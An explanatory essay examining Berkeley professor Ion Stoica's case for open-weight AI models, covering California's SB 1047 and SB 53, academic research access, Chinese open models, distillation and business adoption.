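# Ion Stoica's arguments for open-weight AI models and academic openness

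## Ion Stoica and his opposition to California's SB 1047

Ion Stoica is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of several companies that sell software for data processing and artificial intelligence. In 2024 he opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He argued that openness lets people test new models in public, and that the alternative is to leave AI to a few companies working in secret.

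Stoica directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. The projects listed in his speaker profile for The AI Conference's *AI Regulatory Panel SB 1047 & Beyond* include Apache Spark, which processes large datasets across many machines; Ray, which does a similar job for AI workloads; vLLM, which runs language models efficiently on servers; and Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. He co-founded the video analytics company Conviva in 2006, Databricks in 2013 and Anyscale in 2019. Databricks grew out of Spark and Anyscale out of Ray, and Chatbot Arena later became the company LMArena.

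Some of these businesses gain when open models are widely used. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*, he said that open models help business customers get value from their own data, which is close to what Databricks sells. vLLM is mainly useful to people who have a copy of a model and want to run it. Stoica is on the founding team of Inferact, a company built around vLLM that launched in January 2026 with $150 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). One of its two lead investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose partners had criticized SB 1047. He is also on the team of SkyPilot, another company from his Berkeley lab, which pools computing power from many cloud providers. Dina (2026), in *SkyPilot raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI compute*, listed the head of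 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, among its backers. Inferact and SkyPilot came well after the fight over the bill, and Stoica's interests do not make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason not to rely on his word alone about the value of open models.

### Open and closed models

Training a language model adjusts a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how its developer made it and, in principle, rebuild it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Stoica and most other people in this debate use the software term "open source," usually to mean open-weight models such as Meta's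 Llama series.

For regulation, the most important difference between open and closed models is what the developer can still do after release. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them, ban a customer or switch the model off. Nobody can do that once thousands of strangers have copied the model's weights. Those strangers can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new data to change what it does. They may change its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

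### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature had passed it by August 29. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models," defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

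The bill targeted "critical harm," which included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight and the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, as did other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. This exclusion used a version of what researchers call marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. However, a developer could not defend a release by pointing out that a rival's covered model already gave the same answers.

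Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect a model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the state attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

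Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for breaches of these duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, in addition to damages. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction before a disaster occurred.

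### Where an open release would have met trouble

Much of the public argument was about the bill's shutdown requirement, but the final text applied it only to models and copies "controlled by" the developer, which excluded copies on strangers' computers. The difficulty for open releases came from clauses that got less attention.

The testing procedure had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications," which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. The developer's duty of reasonable care covered both the model and its "derivatives," and the text did not limit this duty to copies under the developer's control. The duty to make derivatives' actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible, and the ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk had no such limit either. A company with a closed model could have met these duties partly by monitoring use and banning accounts,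 but a company releasing weights would have had to do all its work before release, assuming that someone would try to remove the safeguards. An injunction after the upload could have stopped the company from distributing the model further, but could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights online. A stranger spends $5,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, then uses it in a cyberattack on a power grid that does $600 million in damage. The stranger has broken existing criminal law, but SB 1047 places duties only on the company, because the stranger spent far less than $10 million. The company does not have to shut down the stranger's copy, and the attack alone does not make it liable. The attorney general would have to show that the company breached a duty,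 perhaps by never testing how cheap fine-tuning would change the model, and that its release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm. The penalty for a first violation could then be up to $15 million, plus damages.

If the company had tested a stripped version and found that it gave attackers little they could not get from public sources, it would have had a decent defense, although a court would have decided afterward whether it had taken enough care. If the tests had shown substantial help for attackers, the company should not have released the weights. If the stranger had spent $12 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the stranger would have become the developer of a new covered model and would have had to write a separate protocol for it.

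The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $5,000 version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting error made when the $10 million floor was added late, since the June version had no cost condition. Supporters did not read it as a loophole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, took the August text to mean that cheap fine-tunes stayed the original developer's responsibility. The gap would probably not have protected the company in the example, because the bill required it to test the original model for the effects of later modification.

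### What Stoica said and what he signed

Few of Stoica's own comments on the bill are on record. The clearest are in Gizmodo's *AI’s Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law*, from June 2024, two months before the final amendments. He called open source "our best hope to stay ahead" because it brings together transparent safety tests for new models, and he contrasted this with letting "a few powerful companies control AI in secrecy." His argument was about safety and power, and did not address any particular clause of the bill. The same article reported a concern about the bill's text, that Meta might be held responsible for what others made from Llama, but attributed it to opponents in general and not to Stoica.

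In September 2024, Stoica signed an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. His name is first on a list of 228 entries, at least four of which are repeats, and is followed by those of two Berkeley colleagues, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. The list also includes Yann LeCun of New York University and several people from Andreessen Horowitz. The page is dated September 16, 2023, which must be a mistake, since the bill did not exist until 2024.

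In their short letter, the signatories claimed that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses. They wrote that they were "all for thoughtful regulation" if it was grounded in evidence, made AI safer in concrete ways and promoted innovation. Their case is thin by the standard they set for the bill, because they offered no evidence and did not explain which clause would do the damage or how.

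Some signatories added personal messages. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source model development, on which AI research, including safety research, depends. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, warned that large companies would find it too risky to release open weights. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that if courts judge a developer's reasonable care by what its peers do, the safest legal course is to copy them, and safety practice stops improving. Stoica left no message, so by signing he endorsed only the letter itself.

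He took part in at least two public events on the bill. The AI Conference announced him for a panel with Wiener and a reporter from the San Francisco Standard, but no recording or account of it appears to be public. He also spoke in an online debate on September 12, 2024, for which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recruited two supporters of the bill and two opponents. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, listed him with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among the bill's mainstream academic critics. That August, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, publicized a separate statement against the bill by University of California researchers.

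### The supporters' replies, and a bill that kept changing

Other opponents made the detailed case about open releases, but their objections need to be checked against the draft they were discussing. In May 2024 the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected that companies would bear some responsibility for what happened after someone downloaded a model, even though they have little control over it by then. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported the objection, which predated the June amendments. It also reported Wiener's promise to change the bill so that developers would not be responsible for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, and the shutdown requirement would not apply to open models. In July, Fortune (2024) still found opponents who feared liability for customers' modifications, while Wiener called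 the bill "light touch."

Supporters replied mainly by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold. No university lab or small startup was likely to spend that much on one training run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called the requirements "not onerous" and said they would apply only to models so advanced that none were yet known to exist. This analysis, prepared for a hearing on June 18, covered the June 5 version of the bill and amendments then under consideration. The threshold answers the claim that the bill regulated startups directly, but it is a weaker answer to Jain's worry, because a startup that builds on a free model from Meta depends on Meta's decision to release the next one.

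The committee's staff also assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not come with a "kill switch." Critics had some reason for alarm, because in the staff's summary of the June text, the shutdown duty covered "a covered model" without qualification, and the limit to models under the developer's control applied only to derivatives. The final text extended that limit to the covered model itself. Wiener wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) that a developer need not be able to shut down a model no longer in its possession. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated for the August version, stated this explicitly for open-weight models. Mowshowitz saw this as a concession to open developers and found little comfort in it, since open weights are risky partly because a dangerous model cannot be recalled.

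The August amendments went further. By thezvi's account, many of them followed suggestions from Anthropic, the AI company. Legislators

- replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the looser standard of reasonable care;
- limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk;
- dropped the penalty of perjury and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division;
- added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning;
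- exempted harms that someone could have caused with publicly available information.

The amendments did not satisfy opponents. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem, and the AI Alliance wrote that the concerns it had raised in May remained. The veto letter also came after the amendments, so its signatories were asking Newsom to reject the milder bill, although their text does not discuss the changes. Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also opposed the bill, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in September. Their opposition is some evidence against the idea that the bill favored closed developers, though a company may oppose a law even if it hurts its rivals more.

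The letter's claim is only partly true of the bill's final text. The bill put no duties on people who download, study or cheaply adapt a model, and it did not require anyone to recall released weights. But it did create a legal risk for the few companies able to train the largest open models, and that risk would have grown as the models became more capable. How often it would have stopped a release depends on how dangerous such models become once their safeguards are removed.

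### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons that only partly matched Stoica's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and worried about curtailing innovation, two points that are also in the letter. He did not mention open source, although harm to it was the first that the signatories named.

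Newsom's reasoning partly conflicted with theirs. Supporters had used the $100 million threshold as their main reassurance to small developers and academics, but Newsom considered it a defect. A law written to meet his objection could have covered much smaller models, including many open ones. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations."

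Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which a California Legislature analysis described as "much narrower" than SB 1047. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Newsom signed the bill as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but, unlike SB 1047, does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter reporting requirements, and the maximum penalty is $1 million.

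SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, but its duties suit them better. The *SB 53 FAQs*, which describe a draft from mid-2025, explain that a developer would face no penalty for failing to report misuse of an open model if it could not have known about the misuse. The draft also required shutdown plans to cover a model only to the extent that the developer controlled it. It dropped most of what had made SB 1047 hard for open releases. Senator Scott Wiener's office published praise for the bill from researchers including Stuart Russell, who is a Berkeley computer scientist like Stoica. Stoica appears to have taken no public position on it.

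## The argument from academic access to strong models

Stoica's fullest case for open models on record is about universities. He made it in an interview that Sequoia Capital published on January 14, 2025. He called vLLM a one-year-old project, which suggests the interview was recorded in mid-2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, though the bill did not come up.

When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked Stoica about the "brain drain" of AI researchers from universities to companies, he said people used to admire how well American universities, government and industry worked together. He gave the example of the internet, which began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and owed a great deal to academics. For AI, he said, that partnership is "broken." Companies do their research in isolation, universities lack the resources, and the government does not invest as much.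 He gave this as a reason for being "a big proponent of open-source models," and warned that the United States and California would lose in the long term if nobody fixed it.

Stoica said that some of the bigger universities and labs could perhaps spend $1 million or $2 million on training models, while OpenAI and Microsoft were talking about data centers costing around $100 billion. He feared that some academics would give up and "innovate around the edges." They could still do good work on applications, but would find it harder to come up with new architectures, the basic designs of models. He granted that scarcity has often spurred invention, and that he was luckier than most because he had resources outside academia.

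Open models would solve only part of this problem. They do not bring in public money, and by Stoica's account the shortage of it predates language models. Around the time he came to Berkeley, DARPA's support for its computing labs dried up, and the labs turned to companies, including Google, which gave $500,000 a year for four years. An open model does give a university the product of a training run it could never have paid for. Its value depends on what researchers can do with the weights that they cannot do through a paid service.

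### What researchers need the weights for

Researchers who use a model through a paid service send it text and get text back. They can test how well it answers questions, but to find out which calculations produced an answer, they would need to read the model's internal values as it runs, and often change them. They also cannot replace one part of the model with a new design and measure the effect. Some companies sell fine-tuning, but they decide which methods to offer. A company can also retire the version of a model used in a published paper, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

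In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how much these differences matter in practice. For each of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Many did so in several ways, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

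| What researchers did with the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a paid service? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | 67% | To a limited degree |
| Examined its internals | 27% | To a limited degree |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% | No |
| Continued its general training on large new datasets | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
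| Tested it on particular hardware | 1% | No |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed. The 129 papers that used those models all relied on prompting rather than fine-tuning. In a separate search, the team found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data unless a customer obtained a higher limit, and it reported only a few measures of training progress. OpenAI had halved the limit during the study.

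Some of the 258 papers made substantial contributions. In 2022 university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a more efficient way of computing attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, and at least seven other papers in the sample later used it. Researchers in Singapore located the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for safety and edited them to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Stoica's colleague Joseph Gonzalez told Newsom that this kind of safety research depends on open models.

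The study does not show how much research would disappear without open weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so every paper in the main sample needed access to the weights. University researchers contributed to 87 percent of these papers, but universities also publish more than companies do. About 35 percent were collaborations between universities and companies. This is some evidence against Stoica's picture of an industry that works in isolation, although a sample of published papers can't show what closed labs don't publish.

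### Two cheap models from Stoica's circle

The Sequoia hosts named Vicuna among the projects from Stoica's lab. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared on a site called ShareGPT. Most of these were chats with ChatGPT, so this was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training the 13-billion-weight version cost about $300. At that price, the $2 million in Stoica's example would pay for more than 6,000 runs. The $300 leaves out everything Meta had spent on LLaMA, and Stoica's point is that the university did not have to pay for that.

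LMSYS reported that Vicuna reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, but called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation." A language model judge may score a fluent, well-organized answer above a correct one. Vicuna had also learned its style from ChatGPT, which was made by the same company as GPT-4. The score is therefore better evidence that Vicuna sounded like ChatGPT than that it had as much knowledge.

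In January 2025 the NovaSky team at Stoica's Sky Computing Lab released Sky-T1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. The team fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on about 17,000 worked solutions generated by QwQ, another open-weight Alibaba model, for less than $450. On the 30 problems of a 2024 high-school mathematics contest, Sky-T1 solved 13 (43.3 percent) and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 (40 percent), a difference that could easily be luck. Alibaba had not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders could not rule out that the base model had been trained on the contest problems.

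Neither score means much by the standards of 2026, but the projects show that a small university team could work on the same questions as the large companies within months, for less than the price of a laptop. Both teams were fine-tuning, though, and neither tried a new architecture, which is where Stoica was most worried. Open weights help least with new architectures, which usually require training a model from scratch.

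### Academics for and against SB 1047

In August 2024 a group of academic AI researchers signed a statement against the bill, objecting that it would discourage open releases and so harm research, and that the forecasting of AI risks was unscientific. CalChamber described the signers as faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, along with postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, written by opponents of the bill, quotes what is probably the same statement and counts 43 academics from California, 21 from elsewhere and six people from industry. Neither account names the signers, and there is no evidence that Stoica was one of them. He did sign the open letter asking Newsom for a veto, but that letter praises California's academic research without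 arguing that the bill would harm it. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara, who also signed the letter, wrote that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research, but he did not explain how a law about $100 million training runs would do so.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the academic case at more length in a commentary for Fortune (Li, 2024). She argued that universities, already short of data and computing power, cannot train the next generation of researchers without open-weight models to study. She expected the bill's shutdown requirement to deter people from building on such models, though the final text did not apply it to downloaded copies. Li also pointed out that if governments invested heavily in public AI research, academic models could cross the bill's threshold. But a university's model of that size could do as much damage as a company's, so she would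 have needed another reason to exempt it.

Other academics backed the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation." TIME reported that they responded to worries about innovation by saying that it covered only the largest models. The CSET figures support their response. All eight model families had been released by April 2024, and that June the Assembly's staff knew of no model large enough for the bill to cover. So none of the 258 papers relied on a model from those families that SB 1047 would have covered.

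In their statement, the academics began to answer this by complaining about "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models." Presumably they meant that the models the bill left alone in 2024 would soon be out of date. They were right, since a researcher limited to the open models of 2024 would today be studying systems far weaker than the ones people use. The bill would have harmed universities later, and only if it had made companies stop releasing their larger models.

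### Computing power and vetted access

Weights are of little use to a lab that cannot run them. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. At four bits per weight, the largest of these takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics chip. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was one of the two most powerful open-weight models as of August 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which at four bits each take up 1,400 gigabytes and would require eighteen 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them. For work on models of this size, computing power may well limit labs more than access to weights does.

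California's answer is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. It was part of SB 1047, but by late August 2024 it had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study," as opponents complained in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 revived it. That law sets up a consortium to create the cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that supported the law, said the cluster was intended for academics and startups. Wiener, whose SB 1047 Stoica opposed, also wrote a $7.5 billion bond for scientific research in general, which Californians will vote on in March 2028, according to UC Irvine's *SB 895*. He has thus been working on the government's side of the partnership that Stoica called broken.

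Researchers would still need open weights even if they had a public cluster. Training one model at SB 1047's $100 million threshold would cost fifty times the $2 million that Stoica thought a large university could find, and a public cluster is unlikely to give many teams that much computing. Open weights spare researchers this expense. A cluster would help them run the biggest open models and test new architectures at a modest scale.

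Closed developers could also let approved researchers look inside their models without releasing the weights to everyone. Miller and colleagues note that companies could in theory offer far more control and visibility than they do, but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Such access would have one clear advantage over open weights, because researchers could directly study the best models, which are closed. It would suit much of the work on model internals and some fine-tuning.

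It would also leave researchers dependent on the company, which could turn down its critics or change the terms halfway through a project. A contract could prevent some of this, for instance by having an independent body choose the researchers and guaranteeing that old versions stay available. But it could not protect researchers from a government order. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. An experiment running on either would have stopped, whereas a downloaded model keeps working.

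Companies can instead give approved researchers the weights themselves, as Meta did with the first LLaMA in early 2023. Copies leaked online within about a week.

### Weights without data

Some academics think Stoica's remedy does not go far enough. James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the institute that a model released without its training data and code is "not an open model" but "open distribution." Researchers can run and alter such a model, but they cannot trace its behavior to its training data or check the developer's account of its training. Landay wants universities to build and study leading systems themselves.

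The nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists research that needed them. In one project, Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded copies of test questions and showed that such copies can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Nobody outside Alibaba could have run that check on the model behind Sky-T1. Another group, from Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, studied demographic bias in medical uses and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

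The best argument for releasing weights alone is that they already make a lot of research possible. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with open training data, yet researchers still produced 258 papers, most of which would not have been possible with a closed model. A company willing to release its weights may refuse to publish its data for fear of rivals or copyright suits, so an all-or-nothing rule could leave universities with less. Still, Landay's objection has some force against Stoica's position. In the interview, Stoica asked for "open-source models" without saying whether he meant the data too, and the research into new architectures that he wanted to save requires more than finished weights.

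### Who academics depend on in 2026

CSET's count covers papers only through 2024, and there appears to be no comparable count for 2026. Researchers' accounts suggest that they depend heavily on open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi called open models "a lifeline for academic research," including his own. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, a developer of closed models. Ai2 says American researchers increasingly rely on open models from abroad. The two models that Stanford HAI ranked as the most powerful in August, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, are both Chinese.

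Artzi also asked who will keep paying for open models, a question Stoica's argument doesn't answer. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but someone has to buy the hardware and electricity to train a model. If the makers of open models have been distilling closed ones, as American companies allege, then closed labs have been paying part of the cost. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy pays another part. Stoica wanted open models because American universities and the American government were not funding AI research on the scale of industry. Two years later, the strongest models that American academics can download depend on funding from Moonshot and Alibaba.

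## The argument from innovation and concentration in closed labs

In June 2025, Stoica went on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture firm Redpoint, and offered an explanation for China's lead in open models. According to Metacast's *Co-Founder of Databricks & LMArena on Current Eval Limitations* (2025), he believes the United States is "structurally disadvantaged" in open-source AI. He argued that the leading American labs do much the same work in secret, while open releases give everyone parts to build on. The fullest written account, the Interconnect newsletter's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, mixes his points with its author's, so his other interviews are a better guide to his views.

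### Silos and shared parts

Stoica made this argument most fully in *From silos to startups*, published in Red Hat Research Quarterly in summer 2025. He said the frontier labs are "very siloed" and that "each of them is doing similar things," with new ideas spreading mostly when people change jobs or start companies. He argued that experts would get further by building on one another's work, and that the only way he knew to enable this was to give them "shared artifacts," such as code that anyone can use.

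His lab's own vLLM is a good example. The Berkeley team first tried PagedAttention, a method that makes better use of a chip's memory, inside TGI, an open program from Hugging Face. If TGI had been closed, the team would have needed its own system to test the idea. The team then wrote vLLM, and a startup called Neural Magic became its leading commercial contributor. Red Hat bought Neural Magic in January 2025 and that May helped launch llm-d, which builds on vLLM to spread the work of running a model across many machines.

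But model weights are harder to improve collaboratively than code like vLLM. A programmer can send a fix to vLLM, and everyone gets it in the next version. Developers have no equally dependable way to merge a thousand fine-tuned copies of a model back into the original. Others can still build on the weights, as the Sky-T1 team did with Alibaba's, but the original developer benefits less from their work.

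At Columbia University in March 2025, Stoica called for companies to open their data, code and evaluation as well as their weights, as Currin reported in *Ion Stoica Highlights Open-source Efficiency Across the AI Stack* (2025). His position is close to Landay's on fully open models. Few companies have gone that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

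In a December 2025 interview included in the Laude Institute's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), Stoica compared AI with the Manhattan Project and the internet. The Manhattan Project was secret and the internet was open, but both got the best people working on the same problem. He thought a new Manhattan Project very unlikely, and said it would be harder to bring in people from other countries. Still, his example suggests that collaboration matters most, and that openness is one way to get it.

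Stoica has not quantified the duplication. Interconnect's author suspects that a good part of the $365 billion that six large technology companies were expected to spend on AI data centers in 2025 was redundant, but a data center that serves paying customers is not redundant just because a rival has one too.

Some duplication is also useful. Separate labs can try different approaches, and fear of falling behind makes them work faster. After DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, Alibaba's AI team reportedly canceled its New Year travel, slept at the office and released Qwen 2.5 Max on January 28. Stoica could reply that these companies show that labs can compete and still publish. However, he blames fierce competition for the American labs' secrecy, which doesn't explain why Chinese labs still publish when they face competition too.

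### Why Chinese labs share

Interconnect credits China with three advantages: a large supply of AI researchers and industry experts, plentiful data from its factories and other industries, and close ties between universities and companies that make open release the default. It is unclear how much of this list came from Stoica. In the Red Hat interview he said only that the open-source community was moving faster "in other countries." In December he was more specific, saying that the best open models came from China and that his students learned the newest techniques from papers and blog posts by Chinese companies. His students' habits are weak evidence about a whole country, but they do show open research spreading as he describes.

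Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, gave a less flattering explanation on Unsupervised Learning, which had also interviewed Stoica. In *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* (2025), he credited China's progress to private capital and market competition, and said its companies released open models out of strategic necessity. He put the West's advantage in advanced chips at 10 to 15 times. Interconnect partly supports his view. It describes open release as a proven way for companies that are behind to catch up and weaken the leader, and gives this as Meta's main reason for opening Llama.

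Both explanations could be true, since companies short of chips have more to gain from one another's published methods. Sharing should continue after a Chinese lab takes the lead if it comes from the way Chinese universities and companies work, but it will probably stop if it comes from being behind.

### How far behind open models are

Open models were close behind closed ones in September 2026. Mozilla, which favors open models, compiled several measurements.

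| Measure | How it works | Gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combines scores from several benchmarks | Best open model 3 points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimates general ability from many benchmarks | 5 points; the average gap is 8 points, or about four months |
| METR time horizons, analyzed by Mozilla | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | About 4.4 months |
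| GDPval-AA v2 | Compares models on professional work | Kimi K3 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 |

Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a 4.4-month lead can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model could complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. On professional work, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. K3 ranked first at building web pages in blind votes by developers on Stoica's own LMArena.

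The price comparison uses list prices per token (a small piece of text that models process), but one model may need more tokens than another for the same job. These measurements also cover only announced models, so they would miss any lead that a closed lab had not disclosed.

The figures show that open labs can build strong models too. They are weaker evidence that sharing speeds up research, because the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were all closed. But closed labs have more money, and they can read every open paper without publishing anything in return, so their results partly reflect the benefits of openness.

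### Distillation

American companies explain the short lag differently, saying that Chinese developers distill American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged the government to punish foreign developers for large-scale training on Western models' outputs, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, the Chinese models owe much of their quality to research that closed labs paid for, and less to the sharing that Stoica admires.

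The lag alone can't settle the question, because a company that distills has to wait for a better model to come out, and a company that learned everything from published papers would probably also trail a richer rival. K3's first place in web design suggests that its developer did more than copy, since a model trained only to imitate another will rarely beat it. But the developer could still have distilled a model first and then improved on the result. Full training data would help resolve the dispute, but open-weight developers usually keep it private.

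Stoica sees distillation as partly a point in favor of openness, because it lets researchers build on existing work instead of repeating it. The Vicuna team relied on it, but in that case some of the shared material came from closed labs that had not agreed to share it.

### What businesses want

Stoica also makes a commercial argument for open models. He told Sequoia Capital that businesses prefer open models, "everything being equal," because they can run them on their own machines or in a private part of a cloud. This keeps customer data confidential, lets the business check which data led to which decision, and avoids dependence on one supplier. The business can also fine-tune the model on records its competitors lack. An open model only has to match the best closed model at the tasks the business cares about. He acknowledged that companies often begin with the most powerful model they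 can get, and worry about control and cost once they have found a use worth expanding.

He was describing the customers of Databricks, which had trained its own open model, DBRX, partly for them. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who works on Ai2's open models, described the same demand at the Laude Institute's event. She said that organizations with private data, such as hospitals, don't want to share it with closed labs.

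The evidence on business use is less favorable. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the gap was no smaller at larger companies. Asked about obstacles, 27 percent named computing costs, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. So many developers see security as a reason for caution about open models, although Stoica expects it to be a reason to choose them. A business that runs its own model has control, but it also has to do the security work that a closed provider includes in the price.

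### Knowledge, markets and political power

Stoica's argument about silos is mainly that a few companies hold the knowledge. In his 2024 comments on SB 1047, he touched on a different worry, that a few companies will control the market or gain political power, but he has said little to develop it. In remarks collected in CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Ion Stoica*, he said that the big labs' main protection was their capital and that others with enough money could build competitive models. The profile also reports that in October 2026 he argued that no lab had a lasting technical advantage. If so, secrecy slows rivals down but doesn't keep them out for long. He admitted in the same collection that his belief in open source influences his opinion.

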